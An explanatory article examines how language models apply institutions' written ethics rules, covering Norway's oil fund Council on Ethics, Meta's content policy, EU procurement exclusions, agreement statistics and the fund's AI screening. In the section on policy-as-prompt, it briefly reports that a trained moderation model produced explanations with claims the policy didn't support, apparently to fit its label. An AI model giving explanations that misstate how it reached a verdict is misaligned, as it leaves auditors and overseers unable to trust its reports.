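# How faithfully language models apply institutions' written ethics rules

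## What it means to apply an ethics mandate faithfully

An ethics mandate is a set of written rules by which an institution limits itself on ethical grounds, such as companies it will not invest in, posts it will not publish or suppliers it will not buy from. The mandate includes both the text of the rules and the purpose its authors gave them. Applying it means reaching a verdict, such as breach or no breach, on one case at a time (a company, a post, a bid). Institutions have long left this to committees, moderators and procurement officers.

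Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of the work of applying institutions' written rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trained models to check real content against company policy, aiming for better accuracy than the average human reviewer. But this kind of accuracy is only part of faithfulness. A model can misread a rule and still reach the same verdict as a committee, and the misreading will only show up in a different sort of case.

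### Three kinds of mandate

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, invests in about 7,200 companies, and an independent Council on Ethics examines them against the fund's ethical guidelines. The Council's *Annual Report 2025* reprints the guidelines. Section 3 bars the fund from investing in companies that "produce tobacco or tobacco-products". Section 4 allows a company to be excluded if there is "an unacceptable risk that the company contributes to or is responsible ..." harms such as serious or systematic human rights violations.

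The finance ministry repealed these guidelines on 7 November 2025 and replaced them with interim ones, which keep the criteria but suspend new exclusions. The Council now passes its findings to Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, and the bank decides whether to raise the matter with the company as a shareholder. In October 2026 an expert committee proposed permanent changes, which NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises. One of them would lift the ban on nuclear-weapons producers from certain countries allied with Norway. If parliament adopts it, the fund will hold companies it used to exclude, and the reason will be public. Drift, by contrast, occurs when people or models start to apply a mandate differently though nobody with authority over it has decided on the change.

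A platform's content policy sets rules for posts, as the Norwegian guidelines do for companies. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits "direct attacks against people" based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability, but allows attacks on concepts and institutions.

Public buyers have exclusion rules too. *Article 57 Exclusion grounds* of the European Union's 2014 procurement directive requires authorities to exclude any bidder with a final conviction for corruption, fraud, money laundering or a few other crimes. It also lets them exclude a bidder "guilty of grave professional misconduct, which renders its integrity questionable". These clauses affect a lot of money, since public procurement makes up around 15% of the EU's GDP, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. The European Commission proposed a replacement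 for the directive on 9 September 2026. The proposal provides for more automated checks of exclusion grounds, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*.

### Precise rules and open standards

The Norwegian tobacco clause is a product-based criterion, which excludes a company for what it makes, while the clause on human rights violations is a conduct-based criterion, which excludes a company for how it behaves. Investors use this distinction constantly, but product-based criteria are not necessarily easier for a machine to apply than conduct-based ones.

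How easy a clause is to apply depends on a different property, which legal theorists discuss as the choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets its content afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to a particular act. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people planning what to do and for whoever judges them later. Rules also wrongly forbid some conduct and wrongly permit some.

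The Norwegian coal criterion is a rule in this sense. It covers mining companies and power producers that derive 30% or more of their income from thermal coal. A large, diversified miner at 29% falls below that threshold, but a separate threshold of 20 million tonnes a year covers the biggest of them. "Unacceptable risk" is a standard, because the Council has no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

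Both product-based and conduct-based criteria can be rules or standards. One of Norway's conduct-based criteria concerns the sale of weapons to states whose government bonds the fund may not buy, so applying it mostly means looking up a country on a list. A product-based criterion covers "key components" of weapons that violate humanitarian principles in normal use, and deciding whether a part is key can take judgment. Procurement law also contains both rules and standards. A clerk can verify a final conviction from a court record, but someone has to weigh what happened to decide whether it was "grave professional misconduct."

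Content policies often combine precise rules with rules that require judgment. The social network Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) forbid users to share home addresses, and also threaten restrictions for "extreme or persistent toxic or disruptive behavior". Meta lists many forbidden comparisons, such as comparing people to insects or bacteria, but allows slurs that a speaker quotes to condemn them, provided the speaker's intention is clear.

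Kaplow's point helps explain why models appeal to institutions. A standard takes little work to write because it leaves the harder work to whoever applies it, and a committee can apply it to only a limited number of cases. In 2025 Norway's Council, with a secretariat of nine, worked on 363 of the thousands of companies in the fund. A model could give a verdict on every company in the fund. Whether those verdicts would be any good depends on at least three qualities.

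### Consistency, auditability and interpretive soundness

Consistency means that like cases get like verdicts. If two tobacco producers differ only in name and country, both should be out.

Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct a decision and check it. To do so, the outsider needs the version of the mandate in force at the time, the facts the decider relied on, the reasoning and the verdict. Norway has recently lost some auditability. Until November 2025, the Council published its recommendation whenever Norges Bank published a decision. Under the interim guidelines, the results of the Council's work stay unpublished. Its chair writes that its methods have not changed, which may well be true, but outsiders can no longer check. The committee that reported in October 2026 wants the fund to keep publishing which companies it excludes and why.

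Interpretive soundness means that a verdict fits both the words of the mandate and their purpose. The words alone often leave a question open. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares formal, machine-readable versions of legal provisions that different language models produced from the same text. The paper found that the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that categorises people by race from biometric data for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree on this point, so it would be odd to call either group of models simply wrong.

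When a rule's wording doesn't settle a case, lawyers turn to its preparatory works, the reports and debates behind it. The interpretation in these can also change. Parliament has endorsed two official readings of the word "contributes" in the Norwegian guidelines. The Graver Committee, whose 2003 report laid the foundation for the guidelines, required the harm to be reasonably foreseeable and to have a systematic or causal link to the company's operations. The Mestad Committee of 2020 read the word in its ordinary sense and somewhat more broadly, to include violations in a company's supply chain. A model that uses only the earlier report could clear a company that falls under the later reading.

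A decider can miss the purpose of a rule in two opposite ways, and *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them. The study collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, and lawyers wrote up three judgments for each: the one the court gave, a rigid one that applies the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that argues from legal grounds the record does not support. The researchers ran models on 128 of the cases and recorded which judgment each model's outcome was closest to. The four commercial models missed the court's judgment 53 times in total, and 39 of those outcomes were closest to the rigid judgment. Three open-weight models missed it 185 times, and 125 of those outcomes were closest to the unsupported one.

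These results call for caution because the test compares outcomes and does not score the arguments. For one commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the misses split seven to five, which is too close to show any lean. Sentencing is also very different from screening companies, but both errors have obvious counterparts in applying ethics rules. A rigid moderator deletes a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it. An ungrounded analyst excludes a brewer from the Norwegian fund because alcohol does harm, although no criterion covers alcohol.

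A decider can have any one of the three qualities and lack the other two:

- **Consistent only.** A data vendor sells a fund a sealed program that marks every company whose filings contain the word "tobacco" as a tobacco producer. It gives the same answer every time. It also condemns supermarkets and makers of nicotine patches, and the fund sees only a score.
- **Auditable only.** A procurement panel publishes full minutes. They show that it excluded one bidder for handing in a form two days late, which it called grave professional misconduct, and admitted the next bidder, whose form was just as late. Anyone can see what went wrong.
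- **Sound only.** Where a speaker's intention is unclear, Meta's policy is that it "may remove content". An experienced moderator removes one such post on Monday and leaves up a near-identical one on Friday, without a note on either. Each verdict is within the words and purpose of the policy. The two together are inconsistent, and nobody can reconstruct them.

The moderator's case is the difficult one to test. An open standard can allow more than one sound verdict, so testers have to compare verdicts with each other to find inconsistency, because checking them one at a time won't reveal it.

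### What a language model does with a policy and a case

In the simplest arrangement, known as policy-as-prompt, an institution gives the model the text of its policy along with the case and asks for a verdict. In Liu and colleagues' formal description, the input combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The model generates its reasoning and then a label, "violation" or "no violation", which depends on both the input and the reasoning. The system counts the case as a violation if the probability the model assigned to the "violation" label reaches a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold using a sample of cases with known answers, according to how many false alarms and misses they are willing to accept. How strict the policy is in practice therefore depends partly on a threshold that its wording doesn't specify.

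The model's reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model reaches the label, so the label's probability tends to be near 0 or 1 whether or not the case was close. Liu and colleagues therefore have the model reason through the same case several times and average the results.

When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Training it first on worked examples kept the explanations long and orderly, but more of them made claims that the policy didn't support, apparently to fit the label. This matters for auditing because a fluent explanation may not show how the model reached its verdict.

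### Measuring agreement with a committee

The usual way to test a model is to compare its verdicts with people's. Suppose a fund holds 1,000 companies. Its committee excludes 30 and a model excludes 40, with 20 on both lists.

| | Committee excludes | Committee keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model excludes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Model keeps | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

We assume for now that the committee is right every time. Precision, the share of the model's flags that are correct, is 20 of 40, or 50%. Recall, the share of true breaches that the model flags, is 20 of 30, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 0.57 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model can't score well by flagging everything. A model that flagged all 1,000 companies would have perfect recall, 3% precision and an F1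 of about 0.06.

The committee and the model give the same verdict on 970 companies (20 they both exclude and 950 they both keep), so their raw agreement is 97%. A model that excluded no companies would also agree with the committee on 970, but it would miss every breach. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) explains that where negative cases far outnumber positive ones, two raters can reach high agreement just by agreeing on the negatives. Real mandates can be more lopsided than this example. In 2025 the Council on Ethics recommended 17 exclusions and one case of observation in a fund of about 7,200 companies, so a program that cleared every company would have matched the Council more than 99.7% of the time.

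Kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the committee and the model would agree if the committee picked its 3% and the model its 4% at random. Both would exclude the same company 0.12% of the time (3% × 4%) and both would keep it 93.12% of the time (97% × 96%), for a total of about 93.2%. Kappa is then (0.970 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56. The model that excludes nobody gets 0. A common scale, which *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) takes from Landis and Koch, labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Raw agreement and kappa can also rank results differently. In the same paper, two automated classifiers agreed on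 82.3% of one set of cases and 80.8% of another, but kappa was lower for the first set (0.35 against 0.42).

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one outcome dominates, a paradox that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses. A model that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of clean companies has a kappa of 0.89 against a perfect committee when there are 300 breaches among 1,000 companies. With the same error rates, its kappa falls to 0.70 when there are 30 breaches and to about 0.2 when there are 3. A kappa from one mandate is therefore a poor guide to another where breaches are rarer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to chance-corrected figures for this reason.

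*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and argues that kappa measures the wrong thing when the aim is to pick a good judge model, a language model that decides whether something complies with a rule. It argues that if the true answers are known, accuracy should be measured against them and a correction for chance is irrelevant. That is fair when the true answers are known, but with ethics mandates it is unclear whether they are. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement between two raters without one "reliability". Agreement with a committee's past verdicts falls somewhere between the two.

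Committees make mistakes, as people who run moderation systems acknowledge. Liu and colleagues write that labels from trained experts often need several rounds of review and correction. Bluesky offers appeals so that users can point out its mistakes. A committee's silence is also hard to interpret. The Council on Ethics investigates the conduct cases where it thinks the risk is greatest, so it has not cleared the companies it never investigated.

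The worked example counted the 20 companies that only the model excluded as false alarms. Suppose the committee looks again and finds that five of them really are in breach. The model's precision rises from 50% to 63% and its recall from 67% to 71%, with no change to the model, and the committee turns out to have missed five of the 35 breaches.

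## How human committees apply mandates and how much they disagree

How closely a model should match a committee depends on how the committee works and how often a second committee would agree with it. Norway's Council on Ethics is a good example of how a committee works, because until November 2025 it published its reasons company by company. But there is only one Council, so the best evidence on how often committees agree comes from scientific conferences, research ethics boards, company raters and content moderation.

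The finance ministry appoints the Council's five members to four-year terms after nominations from Norges Bank. In 2025 they were a former head of the industrial company Norsk Hydro, a lawyer at the energy company Equinor, a plant ecologist, an economist and a specialist in the law of war. A secretariat prepares their cases.

### One case, from monitoring to recommendation

Two outside services monitor the fund's portfolio for the Council on Ethics, one for products and one for conduct. The Council also follows databases on subjects such as corruption and weapons sales, takes tips from organisations and individuals, and reviews whole sectors on its own initiative. In 2025 it screened 44 casino and gambling companies for money-laundering risk and picked three for closer investigation.

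Monitoring misses some problems because news services concentrate on the large Western companies that most investors care about, while just over half of the companies in the fund are Asian. The media also tend to ignore poor working conditions where people regard them as normal, so the Council has often hired consultants to examine high-risk factories and plantations, though safety concerns can keep them away from the worst places.

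The Council assesses every company that its monitoring identifies under the product-based criteria. There are too many conduct cases to assess them all, so it chooses those where the risk looks greatest. The secretariat then gathers evidence from experts, open sources and sometimes consultants, and writes to the company with questions. The Council thinks a company's failure to answer can add to the ethical risk. Under the guidelines that applied until November 2025, a company facing exclusion for its conduct had the right to comment on a draft recommendation.

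In a letter to the finance ministry in August 2025, the Council described the three tests it applies to a case. It first asks whether the alleged violation is serious and within the scope of the guidelines, then whether the company's connection to the violation is close enough, and finally whether the violation and the company's part in it are likely to continue. Because the guidelines are forward-looking, a company that has stopped committing a serious violation may stay in the fund.

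The Council on Ethics' *Observation and exclusion of companies* summarizes its advice on Eramet, a mining company listed in Paris. Eramet is part of a joint venture that mines nickel on the Indonesian island of Halmahera.

On seriousness, the Council pointed out that the concession lies in a biodiversity hotspot and that the joint venture's own surveys had classed all of it as critical habitat. The island's forest is also home to the O'Hongana Manyawa, one of Indonesia's last uncontacted peoples. Contact with outsiders could kill them because they have no immunity to common diseases.

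Eramet's close connection to the mine was easy to establish, since it operates the mine and indirectly owns 38.9% of it. Most of the possible clearing was still to come, because the joint venture had developed only 27 of the concession's 450 square kilometres and the mine has an expected life of 25 years.

Eramet denied that uncontacted people live in or near the concession and cited recent investigations that had found no evidence of them. The Council gave more weight to a 2010 environmental impact assessment, which had found such groups in the area, and to later surveys that confirmed it. The joint venture aimed for a net gain in biodiversity through protected zones and offsets, but the Council couldn't see how anyone would achieve that after clearing forest of such high value.

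In March 2025, the Council recommended excluding Eramet on both environmental and human rights grounds, and Norges Bank published its decision to do so in September.

Very little of this reasoning comes from the wording of the environmental criterion, which is only "severe environmental damage". The Council had to decide which survey to believe, how far to trust a company's plans and how much forest loss is too much. The summary includes both Eramet's denial and the Council's reason for rejecting it, so a reader who disagrees with the result can see where to object.

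### The workload, and what a closed case means

In 2025, the Council and its nine staff worked on 395 cases involving 363 companies. Two years earlier, the same number of staff dealt with 209 companies. Most of the increase came from the war in Gaza and the West Bank and from financial crime, which the criteria have fully covered only since 2021.

In 2025, the Council closed 174 of that year's 261 new cases without sending a recommendation or a risk assessment to Norges Bank. Eight of the new cases led to a recommendation to exclude. Including older cases, the Council recommended 17 exclusions that year.

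The Council sometimes closes a case without clearing the company. In 2025 it looked at large producers and users of PFAS, industrial chemicals that do not break down in nature, but gave up because it couldn't find out which substances the companies made or in what quantities. Another 11 companies left the fund before the Council reached a conclusion.

This is a problem for anyone building a reference set, meaning cases already decided by people, to check a model against. The set should include companies that the Council investigated and cleared, but not those where it ran out of information. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, because the Council publishes its recommendations and makes none when it shelves a case for either reason.

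### What "contribution" means

In many of the Council's cases, someone other than the company does the harm directly. The guidelines cover a company that "contributes to" a violation. Read literally, that could include almost anyone who sold anything to the wrongdoer, so the Council has had to rely on the preparatory works to apply the phrase consistently.

The Graver Committee thought about contribution in terms of complicity. It required the harm to be foreseeable and linked to the company's operations, and it left out matters over which the company has little control. The economist Tjøtta (2026), in *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral*, describes the fund's framework as casuistry, which judges new cases by comparing them with familiar ones. The familiar case of complicity is the person who opens the door for a bank robber.

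The Mestad Committee moved away from complicity to a broader reading, but still wanted a high threshold for exclusion. To apply that threshold, the Council weighs how serious the violation is and how closely the company is involved. A company can be closely enough involved if its acts or omissions "cause, facilitate or encourage" a violation by a business associate. When a violation is particularly serious and foreseeable, a looser connection may be enough. The committee also gave weight to how much the company's contribution mattered and what the company had done to prevent the harm.

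The Council has added its own working factors for wars and occupations. It considers how important the company's activity is in making the violation possible, and whether the company supplies something specially adapted to the conflict or only makes sporadic deliveries. On this basis, it recommended excluding five Israeli banks in 2025. Some had issued guarantees to builders of homes in West Bank settlements. The law requires these guarantees, so the builders could not have built the homes without them. The Council does not consider operations in Russia sufficient grounds for exclusion.

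The American manufacturer Caterpillar was further from the harm, because its bulldozers reach Israel through the US authorities and are modified for military use before Israeli forces destroy Palestinian property with them. The Council still recommended exclusion because it had no doubt about how the machines were used, Caterpillar had taken no measures to prevent that use, and deliveries were about to resume.

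The Council applies the criterion on weapons sales more narrowly than it is written. The criterion covers sales to states at war that use the weapons in serious and systematic violation of the rules on the conduct of hostilities. In practice the Council also requires, though the clause does not say so, that the type of weapon can be used to target civilians in particular and that deliveries are ongoing or at least recent. The Council investigated several suppliers of weapons used in Gaza and recommended no exclusions under this criterion, mainly because the deliveries had stopped or the guidelines were not meant to cover that kind of equipment. A model given only the clause could easily have flagged those companies on a reasonable reading of the text.

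Product-based criteria can raise the same difficulty. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of purpose-built components, and the Council thought it would be impractical to exclude every company that makes one of them. In 2017 it hired a nuclear weapons expert to advise on which components were "key". It did not consider making delivery systems, such as submarines that can carry nuclear missiles, sufficient grounds for exclusion. The Mestad Committee discussed the question, and in 2021 the revised guidelines added delivery systems, so the treatment of submarine makers changed by official decision rather than through drift.

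### Where Norges Bank departed from the Council

Norges Bank made the final decision on each recommendation. From 2015 to 2025, it excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice. It put seven others under observation, although the Council had recommended exclusion. During observation, the Council follows a company for a set period, normally four years, before the case is settled. For ten more companies, the Council recommended exclusion or observation, but the Bank chose engagement, which means using its position as a shareholder to press for change.

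These counts don't give a rate of disagreement, because the Council's review of the decade doesn't include the total number of recommendations that the Bank decided on. They also don't mean that the Bank found the Council's assessments wrong. Before excluding a company, the Bank had to consider whether engagement might work better, but the Council wasn't allowed to recommend engagement. The two bodies could therefore agree completely about a company's conduct and still arrive at different measures.

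In two decisions that became public in 2025, the Bank chose engagement with the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32, although the Council had wanted both excluded for environmental damage. Neither company is on the exclusion list. A developer who tested a model against that list would mark the model wrong for flagging Rio Tinto, even though the Council had flagged it too.

### The 2025 pause and the proposals of October 2026

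The fund's Israeli investments became a major issue in Norway's 2025 election campaign. In August, the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers used in Gaza (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026, *Kraftige reaksjoner på oljefond-råd*). Later that month the fund announced that it had excluded Caterpillar and five Israeli companies, and the American government objected strongly.

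In November parliament put much of the Council's work on hold. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026), the Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party voted for the Labour government's proposal after a very rapid process. The leader of the Socialist Left Party, which normally cooperates with Labour, called the government's approach a betrayal. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) later said that one reason for adapting the framework was that people abroad may take the fund for an instrument of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly.

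The interim guidelines of 7 November kept the same criteria but changed their purpose from avoiding investments in companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations to identifying such companies so that Norges Bank can consider them in its work as an owner. For example, the rule that the fund "shall not be invested" in tobacco producers became a rule that the Council shall identify them. The section on the Council's work also no longer includes the paragraph that gave companies the right to comment on a draft.

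In practice, less has changed than this suggests. In its plan for the year, the Council (Etikkrådet, 2026) expects to work much as before, keeping in contact with companies and using the same threshold for its risk assessments as it used for recommendations. Still, a test of faithfulness based only on the criteria would show the two sets of guidelines to be nearly identical, although a finding against a tobacco company used to mean exclusion and now means that the Bank will consider what to do.

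On the same day the government appointed an expert committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank. Its report, NOU 2026: 11, came out on 15 October 2026. As NHH describes the proposals, the Council would remain independent and keep assessing the risk of serious violations, but would no longer recommend a measure. Norges Bank, which already uses AI in its own screening, would choose the measure and normally try engagement before exclusion.

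The committee's exception for nuclear-weapons producers would cover companies from allied states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The committee would also delete the criterion that requires the Council to judge how states use the weapons they buy, because it believes criticism of states belongs in diplomatic channels. Tveitdal (2026) adds in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee would keep the coal and climate criteria as they are and let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. This last change could make the mandate considerably harder to apply consistently, because someone would have to decide how much return justifies a given risk of harm.

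In its annual report, the Council briefly mentions AI, which it expects to make information easier to gather but also easier to manipulate, and so to make checking sources more important. None of the main proposals that NHH and the Norwegian press reported is about AI.

The nuclear proposal drew most of the criticism. Oda Indgaard of the Greens called the recommendations "completely crazy" and predicted an ethical collapse if parliament adopted them. The Norwegian Red Cross argued that investing in nuclear weapons would signal that such weapons are acceptable. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance objected to the financial exception, which it thinks will weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice.

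Defenders of the change think the present rule is inconsistent. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on the alliance's nuclear deterrent while its fund can't invest in the companies that make the deterrent credible. The Conservatives' deputy leader agreed. Progress Party politician Hans Andreas Limi similarly said that Norway buys military equipment from some of the companies it refuses to invest in (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026).

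These are disagreements about what the mandate should be, and applying the present text better wouldn't resolve them. Gjedrem wants the pause to end soon. Stoltenberg took no position on the individual proposals when he received the report, and the government plans to consult before making its own proposal. The interim guidelines apply until parliament decides.

The new framework may also rest on different sources. LO (2026), the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions, reports Stoltenberg's assurance that the framework from 2027 will build on the UN's principles for business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. When Norway revised its guidelines in 2021, it decided not to derive either the criteria or the threshold for exclusion directly from those documents. If that changes, some of the Council's past verdicts may no longer be good precedents for people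 or models.

### When two committees judge the same cases

The Council often investigates several companies in the same industry or country together to keep its findings consistent. But it normally gives only one recommendation per case, so its records can't show whether five other qualified people would have given the same advice. Finding that out requires sending the same cases to two committees that don't know each other's answers.

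The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how often two committees agree on the same papers. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the reviewers into two committees and had both judge 166 of the submitted papers. The committees accepted the same 22 papers, rejected the same 101, and disagreed on the remaining 43, or 26%. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers and rejected about half of those the other accepted.

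Raw agreement was therefore 74%, but two committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have agreed about 61% of the time, so kappa (agreement corrected for chance) is only about 0.33. A model that reached this kappa with one of the committees would agree with it about as well as the other committee did.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after submissions had grown roughly fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers and that about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had run the process again. It also concludes that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices.

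These numbers don't carry over directly to ethics mandates. A conference has a limited number of places, so many decisions concern papers of similar quality near the cut-off, while an ethics council can exclude as many companies as deserve it. Scientific merit is also a vaguer criterion than tobacco production, though it may not be much vaguer than "unacceptable risk". Still, the two committees agreed much more often on which papers to reject than on which to accept, which is a warning for any institution that picks a few cases out of thousands. For an ethics council, the equivalent would be broad agreement on the thousands of companies to keep and much less on the few to exclude.

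Research ethics boards offer a closer comparison, because they apply written ethical rules and have no quota. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes a single study that needed approval from the boards at 43 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study from review, although it didn't qualify for an exemption. Ten gave it a shortened review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky.

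This single study can't establish how often boards disagree in general, but it shows that they can disagree about how much scrutiny a case needs, before anyone reaches a verdict. The Council on Ethics makes a comparable choice when it decides which conduct cases to investigate, and a test that compared only final recommendations would not capture that choice.

### Why company raters disagree

Investors who lack an ethics council often buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six major agencies. Correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 means that two agencies' ratings move together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

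The researchers then sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories to see where the differences came from. Differences in scope, meaning which subjects an agency covers, explained 38% of the divergence. Differences in the weight agencies give each subject explained 6%. The remaining 56% came from measurement, meaning that agencies scored the same company differently on the same subject, such as labour practices.

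Differences in scope and weight are differences between mandates, so two agencies that disagree for those reasons may both be applying their own criteria faithfully. Disagreement over measurement is closer to the disagreement between the NeurIPS committees, though not quite the same, because one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases. The study also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores in individual categories, so a company that an analyst likes tends to score well in every category, including ones that have little to do with each other.

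For the same reason, an ESG rating is a poor answer key for testing how well a model applies a particular fund's mandate. The Council has faced a similar problem with campaign groups' lists of companies linked to the West Bank. It finds the lists useful but doesn't recommend excluding every company on them, because many of the lists include any company that has or has had links to the conflict, while the Council requires a close and ongoing connection.

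### When a second body overturns the first

The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up and funds, reviews some of the company's content moderation decisions on individual posts. Meta has to carry out the Board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the Board counted 20 decisions, of which 14 overturned Meta's and six upheld them.

One of the 14 concerned a Brazilian user's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer. An automated system removed it in October 2020 because some of the photographs showed women's nipples. The system missed an exception in Meta's policy, which expressly allowed such images when the purpose was to raise awareness of breast cancer. The post stated that purpose in Portuguese. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case, and the Board criticised the lack of human oversight.

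Fourteen out of 20 is not an estimate of how often Meta gets things wrong, because the Board picked a handful of difficult cases that mattered to many people from more than a million user appeals. The cases that never reached a ruling may be a better guide to ordinary mistakes. The Board shortlisted 130 cases for possible review. Before it ruled on any of them, Meta looked at them again under its own rules and concluded that its original decision had been wrong in 51.

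The Oversight Board's rulings are harder to interpret because it judges posts against Meta's stated values and international human rights standards as well as Meta's content policies. It can overturn a decision that correctly applies a content policy if it thinks the policy restricts too much speech. A model trained to predict the Board's rulings would therefore learn a somewhat different mandate from the one Meta's moderators apply.

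## Finding the facts in investment screening

The Council on Ethics had to decide which survey of the island to believe before it could judge Eramet's mine. A model that reads a mandate perfectly will still reach wrong verdicts if it has the wrong facts about a company. Norway's fund already uses language models to look for such facts. It does not use them to apply its ethics rules, although some press reports suggested that it did.

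### How the Norwegian fund screens new companies

Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund, described the process in its responsible investment report for 2025. On the day a company enters the equity portfolio, a language model scans public information about it, including material that commercial data vendors don't usually cover. If the scan finds a risk on one of the fund's key themes, the model searches further and writes a summary that puts the risk in context. Within 24 hours of the investment, the system flags companies with possible links to problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud. Staff always review the information before they decide what to do. The fund already owns the shares by then, so they are deciding whether to keep them.

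According to TradeArabia's *$2 trillion Norway fund deploys AI to crack down on ESG breaches*, a spokesperson said the fund's team monitoring ESG risk has worked with Anthropic's model Claude since November 2024. The fund's head of AI, Stian Kirkeberg, told a seminar in March 2026 that AI did not yet make investment decisions. He expected the fund to eventually let it make some, with people monitoring it (doi.dk's *Norwegian oil fund will let AI make investment decisions in the future* (2026)).

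The first-day scan is one part of a larger monitoring system. Every quarter the fund screens the companies about to enter its benchmark index and those already in the index or the portfolio. It also follows the news daily and studies particular markets and sectors in depth. In 2025 this work led to 58 decisions to sell the fund's holding in a company or not to invest in it.

| Monitoring process | Companies analysed | Decisions to divest or abstain |
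|---|---|---|
| Screening before entry to the index | 423 | 17 |
| Quarterly monitoring | 695 | 1 |
| Daily monitoring | 200 | 18 |
| Thematic assessment | 281 | 22 |

The fund also began or continued talks with 73 companies as a result. It doesn't break down the 58 decisions by whether a model or a person first noticed the problem, so we can't tell from them how much the models contributed.

In its account of the system, Norges Bank Investment Management gives no error rate and no comparison with human analysts. It reports "multiple instances" in which the fund sold its shares in a company before the market reacted to a risk, so at least some flags were useful. To judge the system, an outsider would also need to know how many flags the staff rejected and how many problems the model missed. Reviewers can catch false alarms if they don't defer to the model, but they won't see a company it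 misses unless they learn of the problem some other way.

Norges Bank's Supervisory Council says in its *Report for 2025* (2026) that the fund's managers rate the risk from AI as moderate but consider that rating very uncertain. They are particularly concerned about data quality and dependence on outside suppliers.

### Why this is not ethical screening

Norway's sovereign wealth fund calls its decisions to avoid companies flagged by its AI tools "financially motivated", because it expects the companies' sustainability problems to cost it money. CIO's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management* instead reported that the tools flag companies that could violate the fund's "ethics policies", and TradeArabia similarly described a search for "signs of ethical and reputational risk". RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* came closer to the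 fund's explanation, saying that the purpose is to avoid financial losses.

Forced labour and corruption matter to both the risk team and the Council on Ethics, but the Council needs evidence that connects a company to a violation. Of the fund's 58 divestments in 2025, 19 concerned human rights. The fund recorded all 19 as exposure to markets with a significant risk of violations, and none as a failure by the company to manage that risk. A divestment therefore doesn't mean the fund has found that a company did anything wrong.

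The two processes can also lead to different decisions about a company from the same facts. If a company uses forced labour but is unlikely to lose money because of it, the risk team could reasonably keep the shares even though the company breaches the mandate. An error rate for the fund's risk flags, if it published one, would therefore not measure how faithfully the models apply the ethics rules.

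In practice, the two processes are not completely separate. Norges Bank has confirmed to its Supervisory Council that it can divest on risk grounds without a recommendation from the Council on Ethics, and it can still do so during the pause in ethical exclusions. Under the proposals that NHH summarised, the institution that runs the AI screening would also decide what to do about the findings of the Council on Ethics.

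### The case for using models

Norges Bank Investment Management finds AI especially useful for researching smaller companies in emerging markets. Data vendors may have little on them, and a scandal may appear only in a small local outlet, in a language that nobody on the team reads. A model can search for such reports about every company on the day the fund first invests in it.

Older methods of adverse media screening have serious problems. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, explain that keyword searches raise many false alarms because they can't tell real allegations from innocent mentions. Human reviewers do better but are slow and expensive. Commercial databases give customers little insight into how they score people.

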